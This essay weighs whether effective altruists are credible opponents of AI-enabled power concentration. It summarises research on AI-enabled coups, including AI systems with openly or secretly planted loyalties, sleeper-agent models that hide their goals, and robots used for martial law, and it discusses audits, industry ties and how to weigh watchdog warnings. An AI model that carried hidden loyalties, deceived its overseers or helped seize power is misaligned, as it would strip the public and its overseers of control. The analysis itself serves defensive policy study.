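# Credibility of effective altruists as opponents of AI-enabled power concentration

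## What AI-enabled power concentration is, and who effective altruists are

Power concentration means that a few people hold decisive control over political and economic decisions, however they gained it. Advanced AI could make it far more extreme than ever before, because a ruler or company with enough capable AI systems would no longer need the people who now do the work. Effective altruism is a movement of people and organisations that use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and then act on their conclusions. Some of the most detailed work on AI and concentrated power comes from people in or near effective altruism, and William MacAskill, one of its founders, wants the movement to make this problem one of its main causes.

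Critics doubt that it can. The movement depends on a few very rich donors, and many of its people work at frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. OpenAI board members with ties to the movement also took part in the failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive in 2023. The dispute is therefore about credibility, meaning how far others have good reason to believe effective altruists' warnings and to expect effective altruists to act on those warnings.

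### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who administer and workers who produce something to tax, and any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar build on this point in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that mature democracies almost never have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In some, the plotters needed to win over only a few battalions because they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

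Civilian projects have the same limit. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run.

"AI-Enabled Coups" considers AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots as well as do desk work. It estimates that a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Whoever commanded them could fight, govern and earn money without other people's cooperation, and strikes would lose their force. The new ruler could even replace the allies who helped with the takeover. This is a forecast, written in April 2025 about systems that did not yet exist, and it holds only to the extent that AI can replace soldiers, officials and engineers.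 If robots lag well behind software, a would-be ruler would still need many people to do physical work.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

A power grab is a deliberate, illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group. It becomes an AI-enabled coup when AI systems do the work that once needed many human supporters. Forethought describes three ways this could happen.

The simplest case is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. Suppose that tensions with a rival power are rising and an army hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. If he then gives illegal orders, some of the robots will carry them out. This can happen even if nobody was plotting anything when the army bought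 the robots. The leader has a legitimate claim to be obeyed, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal.

Hidden loyalty is harder to spot, because the AI system appears to serve an institution while it works for someone else. According to the paper, the most likely culprit is a lab's chief executive, who could replace the research staff with obedient AI systems and order these to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation would pass the loyalty on until a later one ran military equipment. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the head of a centralised US project does this, and combat robots surround the White House when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict. There is a little evidence that hidden loyalty is possible, since researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals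 until they can act on them. The paper acknowledges that such deception was crude and easy to find in 2025, and that it would then have been very difficult to slip into a prominent system unnoticed. The concern is about a later time, when AI does most of the research and outside auditors have weaker tools than the lab they inspect.

The last route is exclusive access to the strongest systems, which does not require the army to adopt disloyal AI. Fewer labs could have such systems as training costs rise and a lab that automates its own research pulls ahead. Inside a lab, employees could lose access to dangerous capabilities on security grounds while the chief executive demands an exemption. The authors imagine a president who shares the best hacking systems with only a few senior officials. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the military's robots, disables some and uses the others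 to impose martial law. Outsiders might notice the danger late because, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, where power could build up undetected.

### Whom the safeguards would bind

The remedies in the coups paper fall on different people, and the table sorts the main ones by who would have to comply.

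| Safeguard | Whom it would bind | What it would make harder |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for how AI systems behave: follow the law, refuse to help plant hidden loyalties or get round security | Labs, executives included | All three routes |
| Contract terms for government use of AI | Labs and government buyers; a government could not change them alone | Open loyalty to a leader |
| Audits for hidden loyalties, ideally by outsiders who can see a model's internals and training data | Labs | Hidden loyalty |
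| Internal security: logged use, approval by several people, development split between teams | Labs, above all their most senior staff | Hidden loyalty, exclusive access |
| Disclosure of capabilities, and shared access for auditors, legislators and other trusted parties | Labs, and governments that run AI projects | Exclusive access |
| Several suppliers for military AI, and no one person in command of enough of it for a coup | Heads of state and commanders | Open and hidden loyalty |
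| No use of government AI for party advantage | Governments in office | Step-by-step removal of checks by an elected leader |
| No single national AI project unless other risks demand one | Governments | Hidden loyalty, exclusive access |

One objection to safeguards against coups is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup is strong enough to scrap the safeguards first. Forethought accepts that this could happen to many of them, but replies that some safeguards can't be undone without another party's consent. It adds that many power grabs are opportunistic, so a leader who never gets an opportunity may never try. It also argues that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, which gives even the powerful a reason to support limits now. The point about opportunism seems the strongest. The argument from uncertainty will work only until one lab or government can see that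 it is ahead.

Labs appear in five of the eight rows, and the paper says that security must hold against even the most senior insiders. Independent groups can draft rules, invent better audits and build agreement, but they cannot bind anyone, so they have to persuade either the labs or governments that can compel them. This is why ties to labs matter so much. A campaigner whose salary, grant or savings depend on a lab has a reason to press for the safeguards its executives would accept anyway and to stay quiet about the rest. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has already grown too close to the companies.

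The coups paper doesn't fit that view well. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while employed at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and the people they thank for comments include MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic. So people well inside the network published a report in which they describe lab chiefs as a leading danger. They don't accuse any particular lab, though, and a general warning is less risky for them than a specific one would be.

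### Concentration without a coup

Power can also become concentrated without a seizure, and Hadshar describes two slower ways this could happen. The first is economic. Democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, and that reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most of the revenue, much as it does in states that depend on oil. The second is the loss of a shared picture of the facts, which she calls epistemic interference. Events may move too fast for people to follow without AI advisers, those advisers may be biased towards the companies that built them, and those gaining power have every incentive to hide it. This could leave people unable to see what is happening, and so unable to organise against it.

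She illustrates the mixture with an invented company, Apex AI. The US government merges all AI development under a nine-member council. Apex holds three of the seats and supplies the council's software. The president then proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models the council runs on Apex's systems forecast collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how elections could continue under these conditions. Parties would pick candidates with the help of biased AI, and voters would choose whoever promised the best state handouts, while a small group decided foreign policy and investment out of view.

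Researchers disagree about which form of power concentration is most worrying. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some worry mainly about deliberate seizure and others about economic forces that favour a few people without anyone intending it. Those who fear seizure disagree about whether the head of an AI lab or a head of state is more likely to seize power. These threats need different remedies, since an audit for hidden loyalties does nothing about a company that becomes too rich to govern. Some remedies may also reduce one risk while increasing another. For example, closer government oversight of labs makes a corporate power grab harder but may make one by an official easier. For slow, unintended concentration, Hadshar leans towards public fact-checking tools and access to strong AI for legislators, judges and journalists as well as the executive branch.

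She also acknowledges that none of this may happen. AI may turn out less capable than she expects, rival companies may keep pace with one another, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Concentration might even have some safety benefit, since a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to cut corners.

The distinction between power grabs and gradual concentration matters for credibility. Someone can campaign against coups without objecting to a friendly lab's ordinary growth, because a coup requires someone with bad intentions. Gradual concentration can happen just because a lab succeeds, so anyone who takes it seriously has to ask whether even a lab with decent founders should become so large.

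### What effective altruism is

The moral argument behind the movement appeared in a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued that anyone who saw a child drowning in a shallow pond would surely jump in, even if it ruined their shoes, and that people in rich countries are always in a similar position, since a donation for malaria nets can save a life. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, says this thought experiment helped inspire the Oxford students who started the movement. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, was founded in 2011 to advise people on careers. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill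 wrote to its team that October asking for a better word than "do-gooder". The two groups came together that year under an umbrella body, whose name, Centre for Effective Altruism, was chosen by vote.

Effective altruists typically compare causes before choosing one, asking how large each problem is, how few people work on it, and how much extra effort could achieve. In charity, this method led them to support bed nets and vitamin supplements, and it led many people thinking about the long-run future to focus on AI.

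The most relevant organisations include the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the community, 80,000 Hours and Forethought. 80,000 Hours has made AI its focus, as its web programme director explains in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, and now lists extreme power concentration among its core problems, along with pandemics, factory farming and global health. Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works, published the coups paper.

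Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the movement's main grantmaker. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By its own count, it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). On the day it changed its name, it said on the movement's online forum that its relationship with effective altruism stayed the same and that it would keep funding the Centre.

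The movement overlaps with, but is distinct from, the AI safety community, the wider set of people working to prevent catastrophe from AI. A person can give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities without having a view on AI, or work on AI safety without caring how people choose charities. The overlap is greatest at the AI labs. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, report that many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed that AI could do both great good and great harm. Much of their concern has been about AI systems escaping human control. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), list takeover by the people who control AI as a separate danger, which remains even if the AI obeys them perfectly.

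### Who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism has no membership list. Singer speaks of tens of thousands of people worldwide. A 2024 survey, which Nolan and Forlini cite, found that respondents were 70% left-leaning and 69% male, with an average age of 32, but such surveys include only people willing to answer as effective altruists.

Many are unwilling to call themselves effective altruists. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, committed fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which made the name a liability. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile essay, attributes the retreat from the name to such scandals. Others call themselves "EA adjacent" for a different reason. In the discussion around *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a post on the movement's forum, one participant guessed that people mostly fear being discounted as partisans, as a declared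 Yankees fan is when predicting a Yankees win. That motive also affects credibility, because listeners who don't know of an allegiance cannot allow for it.

Descriptions differ on whether Anthropic and its leaders belong to effective altruism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, its president, gave to GiveWell in their twenties, but neither has publicly adopted the label. Daniela Amodei has compared herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without belonging to a party. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and counts Dario Amodei among the very first adherents. Both accounts fit the same facts, and the choice between them hardly matters for judging a conflict of interest, because a lab employee who declines the label still holds the lab's shares, and a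 self-described effective altruist who hands out bed nets in Malawi may have no stake in AI.

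## Why effective altruists might lead, and who else could

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an October 2025 memo for the movement's organisers, William MacAskill argues that effective altruists should help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI roughly as AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a human expert and at lower cost. The subjects he thinks they should take up include AI-enabled coups, the preservation of democracy, the welfare of AI systems and the governance of outer space. Many of his colleagues thought at the time that the movement had done its job, and the memo rejects two of their views. Some believed the movement had spotted the importance of AI early and could now fade away while the AI safety community carried on, and others wanted to go back to global health and animal welfare.

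He argues for the list as a whole. Applied to power grabs, the argument runs like this:

1. Preventing people from seizing power with AI matters about as much as preventing AI systems from seizing it for themselves.
2. Almost nobody works on it.
3. The work suits people who follow arguments to unpopular conclusions, and effective altruism attracts such people.
4. No better movement exists.

If all of that is right, effective altruists should make the problem one of their main causes.

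### How well the premises hold

The claim about importance is the least precise. MacAskill says that the neglected AI problems, taken together, are at least as big a deal as engineered pandemics and technical alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), but he does not compare power grabs alone with AI takeover. He admits that his case will look weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover very likely. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving made a stronger claim in a comment under *New 80k problem profile*, writing that extreme power concentration seems to be at least as great a risk as AI takeover. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration second, behind takeover.

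There is better evidence that the problem is neglected. In September 2025 Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organisations, fewer of them full-time. She knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. MacAskill also says that training programmes and fellowships bring a steady supply of recruits into technical AI safety, where some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. Public campaigners, he says, earn much less and get a lot more hate.

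However, the problem is neglected only if it is defined narrowly. Hadshar acknowledges that much of what governments, courts, universities and civil society do already limits ordinary concentrations of power. They are absent only from work on the extreme, AI-driven version. MacAskill doesn't discuss whether that version needs new specialists or needs existing ones to learn about AI.

He thinks effective altruists are suited to the role because they are serious about ethics, eager to find out what is true, attentive to the scale of a problem and willing to make personal sacrifices. His example of such a sacrifice is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up a large part of his family's wealth so that he could speak freely. He also praises "high-decoupling", the habit of judging an idea apart from its associations. That habit is useful for thinking about coups that have never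 happened, but less useful for campaigning. Most listeners want to know who is speaking and who pays them, and someone trained to set such questions aside may underestimate how much they matter to everyone else.

MacAskill covers the alternatives in one sentence, saying that effective altruism is not the movement anyone would design for this work, but "it's the closest we've got", and starting a wholly new one looks less promising. He compares effective altruism only with a hypothetical new movement, not with civil liberties groups, trade unions or any other body that has opposed concentrated power for longer.

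### What the argument leaves out

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that effective altruists would do useful work on preventing power grabs. To lead the effort, they would also have to get labs and governments to accept limits they would rather avoid, because the main safeguards bind both. The argument therefore also has to assume that people outside the movement will believe its warnings, and that its members will press those warnings against their own friends, employers and donors.

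MacAskill hardly defends this. He does discuss the movement's reputation, citing the FTX fraud, left-wing anger about billionaires, right-wing anger about a California AI safety bill, and the technology industry's anger about the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He concludes that effective altruists will be controversial whatever they do, so they should stop worrying about their brand and say what they think is true. This is reasonable advice about publicity, and a movement that stopped managing its image would be easier to trust. He also wants experienced people who have drifted away to acknowledge their affiliation publicly, which would help listeners take it into account. But he treats the anger as a result of having unpopular ideas, when some of it is about conduct and money, which candour alone won't address.

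In his memo, he expects hundreds of people to have very substantial sums to give away because AI companies have risen in value, with new donations running into billions of dollars. He presents this as good news, and it would help the movement fund more work. But it also gives the public a reason to question the movement's warnings about those companies.

One commenter on the memo argued that the movement was achieving more than MacAskill allowed and listed nine recent successes, including Anthropic's place at the frontier of AI, "with ongoing EA influence". MacAskill replied that he loved the list, but most of the items had nothing to do with AI, and his reply should not be read as an endorsement of the company. Still, a movement whose members count a frontier lab among their own achievements will find it awkward to call that lab a danger. Another commenter thought the movement was broken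 and wanted one with enough political structure to show who is in charge and how it deals with bad behaviour. Effective altruism has no body that could commit it to confronting a lab, so outsiders can rely only on particular people and organisations.

Outside views of the movement are not encouraging. Transformer, an online publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found that donors close to effective altruism dominate the funding of AI safety and that researchers, funders and lab staff in the field are often friends, colleagues or partners. Its sources thought that people generally handled these ties in good faith, but the ties at least create an appearance of conflicts of interest. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' former attitude to the field with the suspicion people feel towards religious recruiters. Transformer published these findings despite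 relying on the movement's money, which counts slightly in the movement's favour.

The general press has since reported accusations of cult-like behaviour, for example in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. According to AFP, Dario Amodei, whom many consider a key figure in the movement's early days, now denies any link to it. If the head of the lab closest to the movement finds the association a burden, a legislator looking for advice may too.

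### Advice to hold back

80,000 Hours gives more cautious advice than one might expect from MacAskill's memo. Hadshar advises most readers to keep the risk of power concentration in mind for now, particularly if they work at an AI company or in AI policy, rather than work on it directly. She thinks direct work is probably the best option for people who are well placed to help.

Her reasons are that publicity about how a small group could take over might give ideas to someone who wants to, or lead those who stand to gain to organise against safeguards. It might also start a scramble in which people grab power because they expect others to. She therefore recommends work that a would-be ruler could not easily use, such as audits and transparency rules, rather than detailed descriptions of how a takeover would go. She also prefers gentler language, and thinks "power concentration" is less provocative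 than "power grabs".

She and MacAskill disagree less than it seems. He also expects most people to follow other careers for a while, because few organisations in the field could employ them, and he compares the field now to work on AI takeover around 2014. The grantmaker from Coefficient Giving wanted faster growth, with ten times as many people doing useful work on the problem by 2027, but predicted that the first fifty would have a hard time.

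This caution is in some tension with the movement's best-known work on the subject, Forethought's paper on coups, which describes in detail how a takeover would go. The preference for gentle words is a sensible way to avoid alarming powerful people, but it can hurt this movement's credibility in particular. Listeners will probably attribute mild language to tact when it comes from a campaigner with no ties to the labs, but they may suspect someone with friends at Anthropic of protecting the company.

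### What the movement has produced

Most of the output so far is research and efforts to produce more of it. Besides the coups paper and the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar lists work on auditing models for hidden objectives and on "law-following AI", meaning AI systems trained to obey human laws even when a user orders otherwise. The organisations she names as active or interested include the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute, and two that do technical safety work, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Some of the most relevant writing came from people outside those organisations, including the papers on "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them, and on the "intelligence curse", in which governments stop needing their citizens' labour.

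Funding for work on the problem has followed. The *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* from Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation close to the movement, invited applications on topics including secret loyalties in AI systems, AI companies' own policies, oversight of AI in government, misuse of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Forethought offered newcomers the chance to ask for seed funding, introductions to experts and visits to its Oxford offices through its *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026 and was open to people with no relevant expertise and no concrete idea. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker offered money to people who wanted to change careers.

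The results of this work are harder to judge. Forethought lists several in a funding appeal, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*. It says that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as a main influence on the new ranking of world problems, that MacAskill's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast drew 140,000 views on YouTube, and that Forethought was advising staff at frontier labs on some of the risks it had described. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI, has added AI-enabled coups to a reading list.

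These effects are real, but they are mostly on people already close to effective altruism. The ranking is the clearest case, since Hadshar, who wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours, works at Forethought. The funding is similar. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) tells donors that both Longview and Coefficient Giving have evaluated and endorsed the organization. None of this is improper, and a new field has to start among people who know one another. But outsiders learn little from an endorsement made within the same circle, and none of these results obliges a lab or a government to do anything. The advice to lab staff comes closest, since staff could turn it into rules, though they could also ignore it.

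### The case for humanists

Williams argued in the magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026 that humanists should take the lead on AI because effective altruists have become too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. The first objection concerns conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in the companies, and the second concerns "successionism", the view that AI might rightly take over from humanity. Either objection would stand without the other. By "humanists" he presumably means people who reject successionism.

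The date was well chosen, because Anthropic first sold shares to the public that day. The day before, a public statement attacked the company for the risks it takes. The statement gathered more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, led that campaign, and in 2025 it launched the magazine AI Frontiers. Two months before Williams's article, AI Frontiers published *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), which argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total wellbeing, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

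Williams published in a magazine whose founder was already campaigning against Anthropic and against the ideas he attributes to the movement. Coefficient Giving funded the magazine's publisher, the Center, in its early years, and Elon Musk's lab xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in 2023. By the standard Williams applies to effective altruists, readers should discount his argument a little because of where it appeared. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check his claim about conflicts of interest against public facts.

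The proposal is weaker in what it recommends. "Humanists" describes people who share an outlook, not an organization with members, a budget or legal staff. Somebody would have to do the work, so the comparison that MacAskill skipped is still needed.

### Other possible leaders

The table sets out what the main candidates bring. The entries are broad, and individual groups will differ.

| Candidate | What they know best | Whom they can reach | What they depend on |
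|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | How AI systems could serve a coup, and how to test for it | Lab staff, AI policy officials, large donors | A few rich donors; for many members, lab jobs or shares |
| Civil liberties groups | Surveillance, policing, emergency powers | Courts, legislators, the press | Members' gifts and foundations |
| Anti-monopoly campaigners | Mergers, cloud computing, investment deals | Competition authorities, smaller firms | Mostly foundations |
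| Trade unions | Workplaces and bargaining | Members, employers, political parties | Dues from people with jobs |
| AI ethics researchers | Harm from AI systems already in use | Regulators, journalists, universities | Universities, public grants, foundations |
| Campaigns to ban superintelligence | The dangers of the strongest future systems | The public, legislators, eminent scientists | Donors worried about AI, some of them close to effective altruism |
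| Scholars of coups and democratic decline | How armies, courts and officials give way | Other scholars, some officials | Universities |

Civil liberties groups look strongest against a government that misuses AI. They have fought for years over mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and secretive state use of AI, all of which are on Longview's list. They can sue, which effective altruists rarely do, and they seldom have much to lose if a lab's shares fall. But they are less prepared for a hidden loyalty inside a private company's model, because there may be no visible act to challenge until it is too late, and finding the evidence takes technical skill.

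Anti-monopoly campaigners think concentration in AI has already begun. In the European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power*, eight research teams that the philanthropic fund had backed since November 2024 reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud computing on which others build AI, dominate the distribution of models and shape start-ups by investing in them. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. These researchers name companies, whereas Forethought's paper accuses no particular lab. They are also the natural opponents of slow, economic concentration. Their remedies may conflict with safety, though, because breaking up a dominant firm spreads power but can also leave more companies racing one another and cutting corners.

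Unions are worth involving now, while strikes still have force, because they will lose it once machines do the work. Unions can also reach large numbers of ordinary workers, which no think tank can do. They know little about frontier AI, and their members may care more about next year's jobs than about a coup in the 2030s, but protecting jobs overlaps a good deal with keeping employers and governments dependent on human consent.

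AI ethics researchers would be the hardest group to bring into a coalition led by effective altruists. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group, accepts that society should consider long-term risks and use evidence, but rejects effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in our choices now) as guides to the social and political effects of AI. In its position paper, it says that they receive "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions and the politics allied to them, including those of the current US administration. Yet that administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini reported in September 2026. Being disliked by both sides probably shows that the movement has few friends to vouch for it, rather than that it is independent.

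A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would block the most extreme scenarios. Hadshar's list of remedies does not include one. People who want a ban can demand it without asking a lab for access or cooperation, a freedom many effective altruists lack. But a would-be ruler might be able to take power with less capable AI, so the ban would have to cover that too. Enforcing it would also require a state strong enough to stop every forbidden project, and that state would itself need oversight.

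The movement already relies on scholars of coups. Hadshar's profile uses the political scientist Erica De Bruin's cases in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in 1964, 60 did the same in Dahomey in 1967, and 10 carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. It also uses Naunihal Singh's explanation that coups are coordination games, which plotters win by keeping other units from organising against them. For the design of safeguards, this implies that defenders need to make sure loyal forces can see what is happening and trust one another, as well as stop robots from obeying illegal orders. These scholars are independent of the labs, but few are campaigners, and most have had little reason until now to study AI.

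### Sharing the lead

No single group has to lead, though MacAskill and Williams both write as though one must. Different threats call for different people. Technical researchers near effective altruism could design audits for hidden loyalties, civil liberties lawyers could fight for limits on government use, and anti-monopoly campaigners could challenge the companies' size. A smaller role for effective altruism has support within the movement. According to StationLM's *It's Crunch Time*, an automated summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, effective altruism may do best as an incubator of careful but speculative research that other communities avoid because it is uncertain and brings no prestige. The history of work on AI-enabled coups fits that description well. The movement has been good at describing a danger before others took it seriously, but that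 doesn't mean it would be good at persuading a parliament to act.

It is also awkward in principle for a small group to lead the opposition to concentrated power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises the AI safety field for assuming that a few very smart people could save the world without anybody's help or permission, and argues that its preference for working quietly left a gap that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled. If a small group of experts and donors decides privately how to prevent rule by small groups, it will not convince many people, even if its proposals are good.

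Shared leadership has drawbacks. Partners would disagree about remedies, since a campaign to ban the strongest AI systems cannot easily join one to give legislators and rival firms access to them. More groups talking publicly about takeover would increase the backfire Hadshar worries about. The movement's reputation can also affect how people see its partners. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a piece in a hostile partisan newsletter, presents Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation aimed at conservatives, as a fake grassroots movement built with effective altruist money. Its author has an obvious interest in discrediting regulation, but a conservative legislator who hears the accusation could easily use it as an excuse to stop listening.

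Much therefore depends on who funds the partners. If unions and civil liberties groups took up AI with grants from Longview or Coefficient Giving, they would have more staff for it but would lose some of the independence that made them attractive as partners. Members' dues and unconnected foundations would bring in less money but would leave them free to criticise both Anthropic and the movement's donors.

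## How ties to the industry change the worth of a warning

Debates about effective altruists and the AI industry usually conflate three questions: whether a given argument is sound; whether the person making it will speak up and act even if they lose money, friends or a job; and whether the people who need to hear the warning will believe it. A campaigner with a sound argument may be too timid to press it, or may press it and be ignored.

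Industry ties don't affect whether an argument is sound. Forethought's claim that AI could replace the soldiers a dictator needs depends on what robots and software can do, and it would be no better or worse if Anthropic had paid for the research. But readers can disregard ties only when they can check the argument themselves. Ties matter more as claims depend more on private access. If a researcher reports having looked inside a lab's model and found no hidden loyalty, outsiders can't repeat the inspection and have to trust the researcher.

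Ties to the industry matter most to whether someone will speak and act. A watchdog is captured when it can no longer reach findings that hurt those it depends on, and this can happen without anyone lying. The fear that donors with Anthropic shares will capture the movement is therefore about whether its members will speak and act, and the people who have resigned from labs are evidence on the same question. Williams's charge is also about conduct, and it gives no reason to reject the coups paper.

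The industry ties that affect whether an audience believes a warning are the ones it thinks the speaker has. A listener who wrongly thinks a campaigner takes a lab's money will discount her warning as heavily as if she did.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and speaking against one's interest

Psychologists who study persuasion usually divide a source's credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how well placed listeners think the speaker is to know the truth, and trustworthiness is how likely they think the speaker is to tell it. A job at an AI lab tends to raise a speaker's perceived expertise and lower their perceived trustworthiness. Anthropic's researchers know things about its models that a civil liberties lawyer can't find out, and they have reasons to keep some of this quiet.

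A statement against the speaker's own interest avoids this problem. If an oil executive says that burning oil heats the planet, greed can't explain the statement, so listeners can infer that he probably believes it. American courts reason similarly when they make an exception to the hearsay rule for statements that damage the person who made them. There is some evidence that investors do too. Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest cites research in which managers who released bad news about future earnings came across as more credible, at least in the short term.

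Ties to the industry make a warning more credible only if giving it goes against the speaker's interests. A lab chief who warns that AI in general is dangerous may lose very little, since the warning also advertises how powerful his product is. He would lose more by saying that his own company has become too powerful.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the situations a watchdog looks at are dangerous. An independent watchdog raises the alarm in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. A watchdog with ties to the industry is more reluctant, and raises it in 40% of the dangerous cases and 2% of the safe ones.

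Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The independent watchdog raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so each of its alarms has an 80 in 170 chance of being correct, or about 47%. The tied watchdog raises 40 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so each of its alarms has a 40 in 58 chance, or about 69%.

| | Independent | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before anyone speaks | 10% | 10% |
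| Chance of danger after an alarm | about 47% | about 69% |
| Chance of danger after silence | about 2.4% | about 6.4% |
| Dangers missed, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |

An alarm from the tied watchdog is stronger evidence of danger than one from the independent watchdog, but its silence is less reassuring. Someone who can have only one should probably still choose the independent watchdog, because missing a coup is much worse than a false alarm. Having both is better still. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance of danger is about 95% when both raise an alarm and about 35% when only the independent watchdog does. But people who share friends and funders will often make the same mistakes, and then a second alarm adds less.

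The extra weight of the tied alarm also depends on ties suppressing false alarms more than correct ones. In the example, ties halve the correct alarms but cut the false ones to a fifth, which would fit insiders who know a lot and speak only when they are sure. If ties instead suppressed correct and false alarms equally, say to 40% and 5%, the tied alarm would raise the chance of danger to 47%, the same as the independent one. If they mainly suppressed correct alarms, leaving 20% and 5%, the chance would rise only to about 31%. Worry among Anthropic's friends is therefore strong evidence if those friends are careful, and much weaker if they have mostly been ignoring signs of danger.

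### Softened and selective alarms

Ties can also change the wording of an alarm. Suppose the tied watchdog gives half its alarms in full and describes the other half only as "some concerns". If it uses that phrase only for alarms, a listener who knows this can still infer a 69% chance of danger. If it also uses the phrase for trivial problems in 90 of the safe cases, the chance falls to about 17%, and 20 of the 40 real dangers it noticed get the same wording as the trivial problems.

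Stock analysts offer a parallel. An investment bank may earn fees for selling a company's new shares while its analysts advise investors on whether to buy them. *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) compared such analysts with others covering the same kind of share sale. The tied analysts gave more favourable recommendations. Share prices responded about equally to a "Buy" from either group, but over three days they fell significantly more after a "Hold" from a tied analyst. Investors apparently guessed that a tied analyst who wrote "Hold" often meant "Sell". *Who Listens to Analysts* (Puckett, 2004) also found a stronger reaction to "Hold" and "Sell" advice from tied analysts, but no general optimism in their recommendations.

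A watchdog's warnings lose more value when it targets labs selectively than when it softens its criticism. Suppose the watchdog has ties to one lab and is keen to criticise its rival, so it raises the alarm about the rival in 80% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. After an alarm about the rival, a listener should put the chance of danger at only about 23%, against 69% after the same alarm about the friendly lab. A listener who treats both warnings alike will worry too much about the rival and too little about the friendly lab, even if the watchdog believes everything it says.

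### What money does to findings

Medicine has good data on how industry ties affect research, because clinical trials usually name their funders and there are thousands to compare. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often.

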